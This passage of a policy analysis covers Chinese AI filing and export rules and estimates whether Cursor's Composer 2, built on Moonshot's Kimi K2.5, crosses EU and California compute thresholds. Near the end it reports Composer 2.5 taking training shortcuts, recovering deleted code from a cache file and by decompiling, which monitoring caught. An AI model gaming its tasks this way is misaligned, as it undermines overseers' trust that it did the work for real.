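Subsidies also favour filed models. Under its *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026), 北京经济技术开发区, a development zone in Beijing, refunds up to half of what an organisation spends on using AI models, to a maximum of 5 million yuan, but only for model services on file with the CAC. An eligible factory that spends 4 million yuan on a filed model could get 2 million back, but would get nothing for an unfiled one.

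### When a cloud company's customer offers the service

A cloud company that only rents out chips isn't offering a generative AI service. If a start-up in Chengdu rents chips from Alibaba Cloud, loads a model it has fine-tuned and opens a public chatbot, the start-up is the provider and has to file the service, while Alibaba Cloud doesn't.

If Alibaba Cloud runs the model itself and sells API access, it is probably a provider too, at least when its customers use the model to serve the public. The definition in the Measures expressly includes companies that provide services through APIs. By contrast, a US cloud company selling access to Kimi K3 in Frankfurt would owe none of a provider's duties under the EU AI Act.

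A host that is not a provider may still have duties as a "technical supporter". The term comes from China's older rules on deep synthesis (using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video), which took effect on 10 January 2023. These rules require technical supporters to manage their training data and regularly review their algorithms. According to Han Kun's 2026 overview of Chinese AI regulation, technical supporters must also file their algorithms if the service could shape public opinion. The algorithm filing is separate from the filing for a generative AI service and includes a self-assessment and a public description of how the algorithm works.

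A cloud company that supplies the model easily fits the term "technical supporter". One that supplies only chips and electricity fits less well, but the definition is loose enough that a regulator could try to include it. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires any host that discovers a customer publishing prohibited information to stop the information from spreading, keep a record and report it.

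### Duties about content and data

The Measures treat a provider as the producer of the content its service generates. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem by retraining the model or by other means, and report to the authorities. A travel company that calls someone else's model through an API can add filters or switch models, but it can't retrain the model it calls, so it needs a contract that obliges the developer to help.

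Article 4 of the Measures bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms national unity or promotes terrorism, along with pornography and false, harmful information. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property. The 2025 standard lists 31 risks based on these duties, and at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must contain none of them. The model must also refuse questions that clearly invite illegal answers, but not ordinary questions about subjects such as Chinese history.

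The provider must sample each training data source before collecting from it and reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. It must also get people's consent to train on their personal information and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training.

These duties only partly cover catastrophic risk. Instructions for making a bomb could count as prohibited content, and a provider that discovered its service was giving them out would have to act. But the standard does not require a provider to test whether its model could escape human control or help someone design a biological weapon. California's SB 53, by comparison, requires the largest frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks before releasing a model.

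The 2024 document came closer to addressing those dangers. In it, TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of AI in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. TC260 set no test or threshold for any of these risks, and the requirements in the 2025 standard do not include this passage.

New rules in 2026 have mostly extended the same approach to more services. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in its July 2026 newsletter that interim measures for AI that imitates human interaction took effect that month, and that the first stage of a CAC campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. China's planning agency promised faster work on a general AI law. That law could introduce duties for the most capable models, but for now a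 provider's duties do not grow with its model's training compute.

### Limits on sending weights abroad

China is also considering controls on how its companies supply models to other countries. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export restrictions. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI.

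According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but not providing access through an API. A lab in Hangzhou with such a model could run it at home and sell API access to a bank in Madrid. The lab would need a licence to put a copy of the weights on a server in Frankfurt for the same bank, and couldn't do so at all if the technology were on the prohibited list.

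This would give Chinese developers a reason to serve foreign customers from China instead of through US or European hosts. European customers would then have to send their data to China, and the developer could cut them off.

The proposal has not ended open releases. On 22 October, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account also assured AI companies that they could continue their commercial plans as usual.

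Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 19 days after the ministries made their proposal. If the ministries adopt the proposal, they could stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of its next model.

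## Cursor's Composer 2, a US product built on a Chinese open-weight model

The US company Cursor appears to have used about three times as much compute to train its programming model, Composer 2, as Moonshot used to train the underlying Chinese model. If so, Cursor's compute was about nine times the EU's one-third threshold, and Cursor probably became the provider of a model with systemic risk. Composer 2 is still well below California's threshold for a frontier model.

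These conclusions are based on publicly available figures, and neither company has published its total compute. No regulator appears to have said publicly whether it regards Cursor as Composer 2's provider.

### How the Chinese base became public

Anysphere, which makes the Cursor code editor, released Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming its base model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer called Fynn found out within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a local debugging program, which showed a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that Moonshot released in early 2026, between K2 and K3.

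Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, soon confirmed the discovery. In a post of 20 March, which Dataconomy reproduces, he said that only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to mention Kimi in the announcement. Moonshot, posting from its Kimi account, congratulated Cursor and described the use of K2.5 as part of an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks, the US host.

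Cursor has been open about the base since then. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush names K2.5 and thanks its developers, and Cursor named K2.5 again when it launched Composer 2.5 in May. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August at an implied value of $60 billion, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*.

### Estimating the compute

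Moonshot trained K2.5 in two main stages. It first trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). It then continued the training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) puts K2.5 at 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The usual rule of six FLOP per active weight per token then gives:

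- K2: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Continued training for K2.5: 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion = 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP
- Total for the base: 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

If this total is a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, the finished model took about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor contributed 1.8 × 10^25. The one-third threshold for a base of this size is only 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor's contribution would cost roughly $25 million on rented Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour. Digital Applied (2026) puts Cursor's annual revenue above $1 billion, so the company could plausibly have spent that much.

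The number of active weights adds little uncertainty. Using NVIDIA's figure of 32.86 billion instead of 32 billion raises the estimate for the base by less than 3%. A larger uncertainty arises because the formula leaves out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning and any private training data it generated with other models. Moonshot has published no FLOP total that would include them.

Robinson's figure of about a quarter is also approximate. If the true share was between 20% and 30%, and the estimate of the base model's compute is off by up to 30% in either direction, Composer 2's total lies between 1.4 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That whole range is above the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk and below California's 10^26.

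The estimate of Cursor's contribution also depends on what Robinson meant by "the base". If he counted only the second stage of Moonshot's training, Cursor's contribution falls to about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is still one and a half times the compute Moonshot used in both stages, and the two companies' combined total is still about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Cursor's later figures suggest that it counts both stages. Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to Cursor's own training and divides the rest between K2 and K2.5. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads the page's chart as giving them 7.5% each. An equal split closely fits the estimates of 3.0 and 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. On these figures, Composer 2.5 took about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor contributed 3.3 × 10^25.

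Robinson didn't say whether he was comparing FLOP, chip-hours or money. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, so a comparison of chip-hours would exaggerate Cursor's share of the FLOP. But Cursor's true compute would be below a third of the base model's only if Cursor had overstated it about ninefold.

### Leaving out the reinforcement-learning attempts

The best argument for a much lower figure is about what counts as training. Cursor first continued K2.5's pre-training on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

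During reinforcement learning, Fireworks generated the model's attempts at tasks on clusters in the United States and Europe, while Cursor updated the weights on a separate training cluster. After every step, Cursor sent Fireworks only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights.

If K2.5 took less than 10^25 FLOP, the narrower count applies to the one-third test, and Cursor could argue that this count excludes the attempts. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* does not give the share of compute that went into attempts, so the table covers several possible shares.

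| Share of Cursor's compute spent generating attempts | Cursor's remaining compute (FLOP) | Remaining compute as a share of the base | Base plus remaining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 × 10^25 | 300% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 25% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 225% | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 8.8 × 10^24 | 150% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 80% | 3.5 × 10^24 | 60% | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| 90% | 1.8 × 10^24 | 30% | 7.6 × 10^24 |

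Cursor escapes the one-third test only if generating attempts took up more than eight-ninths of its compute, which is very unlikely. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so if Cursor trained on every token it generated, generation would account for a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute. To reach eight-ninths, Cursor would have had to discard all but one token in 24 and do no continued pre-training. It did a good deal of continued pre-training, and it chose not to discard attempts that ran past the maximum length.

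Cursor has less room to argue about the 10^25 threshold, because the cumulative count includes the attempts. Even if a court excluded them, the total would fall below 10^25 only if they made up more than about three-quarters of Cursor's compute.

Cursor also could not rely on the fixed thresholds for modifiers who don't know the original model's compute. Robinson must have had some estimate of that compute to give the base model's share, and Cursor's contribution is five times even the higher fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

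### Whether Composer 2 meets the rest of the definition

For Cursor to be a provider, Composer 2 must be a general-purpose model as well as meet the compute criterion, and Cursor must have placed it on the EU market under its own name and on its own account.

Composer 2 produces language, and its training took more than a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP that normally marks a general-purpose model. Cursor could argue that the model is still too narrow, because the *Composer 2 Technical Report* says Cursor specialised it "entirely on coding ability". But the Commission's example of a narrow model can only transcribe speech, whereas Composer 2 answers questions, writes plans, searches the web and operates a computer through typed commands.

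Programming is also broad, since a request to a coding agent might involve tax rules or medical records. The AI Office could test Composer 2's generality by giving it tasks unrelated to code, such as translating a letter. K2.5 could do many such tasks, and nothing Cursor has published suggests that its training removed those abilities. Composer 2 is therefore very probably general-purpose.

The model reaches customers only through Cursor's products. VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* found no sign of a separate general-purpose API. The lack of one makes no difference in the EU, where a developer also places a model on the market by putting it inside its own app. Cursor does so if a programmer in Berlin pays for Cursor and selects Composer. Fireworks generated some of the training attempts in Europe, but training a model somewhere does not place it on the market there.

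Cursor's role as a model supplier became clearer with Composer 2.5, which customers can use to build their own agents through Cursor's development kit. A German company that sold such an agent would be an integrator, entitled to documentation from the model's provider.

The condition about names is the easiest to meet. Cursor sold the model as Composer 2 and at first did not mention Kimi, so legally customers had only one company to regard as the model's maker. Cursor has since added a banner to the Japanese version of its page announcing that Cursor has become Grok Build, after the models of SpaceX's AI division, but a new name for the editor would not change who trained Composer.

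Two other companies took part, but neither seems to have been in charge. Fireworks ran the model during training, and one of its engineers worked at Cursor for several months, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. But Cursor chose the tasks and rewards, updated the weights and sold the result, so Fireworks looks like a contractor. Moonshot authorised the use of its model, which is different from asking Cursor to improve it. If Cursor had been working for Moonshot, Cursor's changes would have counted as Moonshot's own.

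The test scores also suggest that Cursor changed the model significantly, and significant change is the legal standard behind the one-third test. On Cursor's own benchmark, which uses real tasks from its engineers, K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On the public Terminal-Bench, Cursor measured 47.3% for K2.5 and 61.7% for Composer 2.

The evidence is weaker on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software bugs. Cursor measured 65.1% for K2.5 and 73.7% for Composer 2, but Moonshot had reported 73.0% for K2.5 using its own set-up. Composer 2 also had an advantage on Cursor's benchmark because Cursor had trained it with the tools used in that benchmark, though familiarity with the tools is unlikely to explain all of the 25-point gain.

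### What Cursor and Moonshot would owe

As the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Cursor would owe both the basic duties and the safety duties. It does not release Composer's weights, so it could not use the open-source exemption even if the model were smaller. As a US company, it also needs an authorised representative in the EU.

Cursor could try to show that Composer 2 does not match the most advanced models, but its own publicity would make this difficult. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls it "a frontier-level coding model" and shows it scoring above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and just below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Cursor's own benchmark. Cursor would have to argue that the model was near the frontier in programming but well behind it in other ways that matter for systemic risk. That might be true, but programming skill is closely related to hacking skill, which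 is likely to be one of the AI Office's main concerns.

The documentation duties cover only what Cursor added. Cursor could easily describe its training methods because it has already published much of the detail. The public summary of training data would take more work, because the technical report describes the data for continued pre-training only as a large mix dominated by code. Cursor also uses customers' interactions with Composer as a training signal and can release several improved versions in a day. These updates don't each create a new model, but Cursor must keep its documentation current.

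The safety duties cover the whole model, so Cursor would have to assess abilities that came from Moonshot without having seen Moonshot's training data. Other risks came from Cursor's own training. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to restore a deleted feature of a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct missing code. Cursor caught these shortcuts with monitoring tools. Moonshot could hardly have predicted them from K2.5, which supports the Commission's view that a developer cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications.

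Moonshot remains the provider of K2.5 but has no duties for Composer 2. If K2.5 is below 10^25 FLOP and its licence meets the conditions for open source, Moonshot only has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If Moonshot's reinforcement learning and data generation added more than about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, K2.5 would be over 10^25 FLOP and in the systemic-risk class, and Moonshot would have the full set of duties.

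The two companies may also have different deadlines. Moonshot built K2.5 on the same pre-training run as K2, so it has until August 2027 to comply if K2 reached the EU market in July 2025. Cursor gets no such extension because its modification is a new model from a new provider, and it would have owed its duties from the model's release in March 2026. Moonshot might not have to publish anything about K2.5 until more than a year after that.

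### California and China

Composer 2 does not make Cursor a frontier developer under SB 53, whether or not the compute used to train the base model counts. Cursor's own training took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and the total including the base model is about 2.3 × 10^25. Both are well under the law's threshold of 10^26. For Composer 2.5, the figures are 3.3 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25.

SpaceX's purchase doesn't change this. SpaceX's AI division, which makes the Grok models, is very probably a frontier developer already, and its revenue counts as an affiliate's. But California's transparency reports cover frontier models, and a change of owner doesn't make Composer 2 a frontier model.

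In China, the size of Cursor's training run would not matter. Cursor would be a provider if it offered Composer to the public in mainland China, even if it had changed nothing in K2.5. It might not have to file the service with the authorities, because a programming tool has less power to shape public opinion than a general chatbot.

### Companies that change Kimi less

Most companies that use K2.5 are in a much simpler position. Microsoft offers it in its cloud catalogue as "FW Kimi K2.5" and marks the model's technical details and training cut-off date as information "the provider has not supplied" (Microsoft's *FW Kimi K2.5* page). Microsoft is not the model's provider under the AI Act, so it does not have to supply the missing information. An integrator in the EU would have to ask Moonshot for it.

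A company that fine-tuned K2.5 on a billion tokens of customer-service conversations would use 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the one-third threshold. It would need about 10 trillion tokens to reach the threshold through ordinary training.

| What the company does with K2.5 | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of the base | EU provider of the result? | Frontier model under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
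| Serves it unchanged, as Microsoft does | 0 | 0% | No | No |
| Fine-tunes it on a billion tokens | 1.9 × 10^20 | 0.003% | No | No |
| Trains Composer 2 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 300% | Probably, with systemic risk | No |
| Trains Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 570% | Probably, with systemic risk | No |

Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen models is probably closer to the second row than the third, though Airbnb has not published its compute. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a fine-tuned Qwen model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, and an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. Millions of people may depend on such a system even if its operator's compute is far below the EU's threshold.

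### Pressure to drop Chinese models

Congress has focused more on where Composer's base model came from than on who is now responsible for Composer. Two House committees opened an inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, and later added the delivery company DoorDash. Their report of 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026) compares Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove from US networks. The committees think the models will be harder to trace than the equipment, because anyone can download, adapt and rename a model and put it in another product.

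Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Constantin notes that the company has made no decision and set no timetable. DoorDash told the committees that it could take up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Bot Mutiny found no accusation that any of the three companies broke the law in the parts of the report it reviewed.

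The report has no legal force. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). A separate bill that advanced in September would promote US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026).

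A ban based on origin could treat Composer very differently than the EU's AI Act does. Under the Act, Cursor did enough training to become responsible for the model. Under a ban that covered modified versions, Composer 2.5 could still count as Chinese even though Cursor supplied 85% of its compute, and further training would not change that. The committees also recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. With one, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi without anyone having to intercept the editor's traffic.

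In its May announcement, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new model will take about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly four times California's threshold. SB 53 covers a company once it begins training a frontier model, so whichever company started the run probably became a frontier developer then, if it was not one already. Replacing Kimi with this model would bring Cursor's models under California's law for the first time, and Cursor would still have EU duties for Composer 2 and 2.5 as long as it kept selling them.
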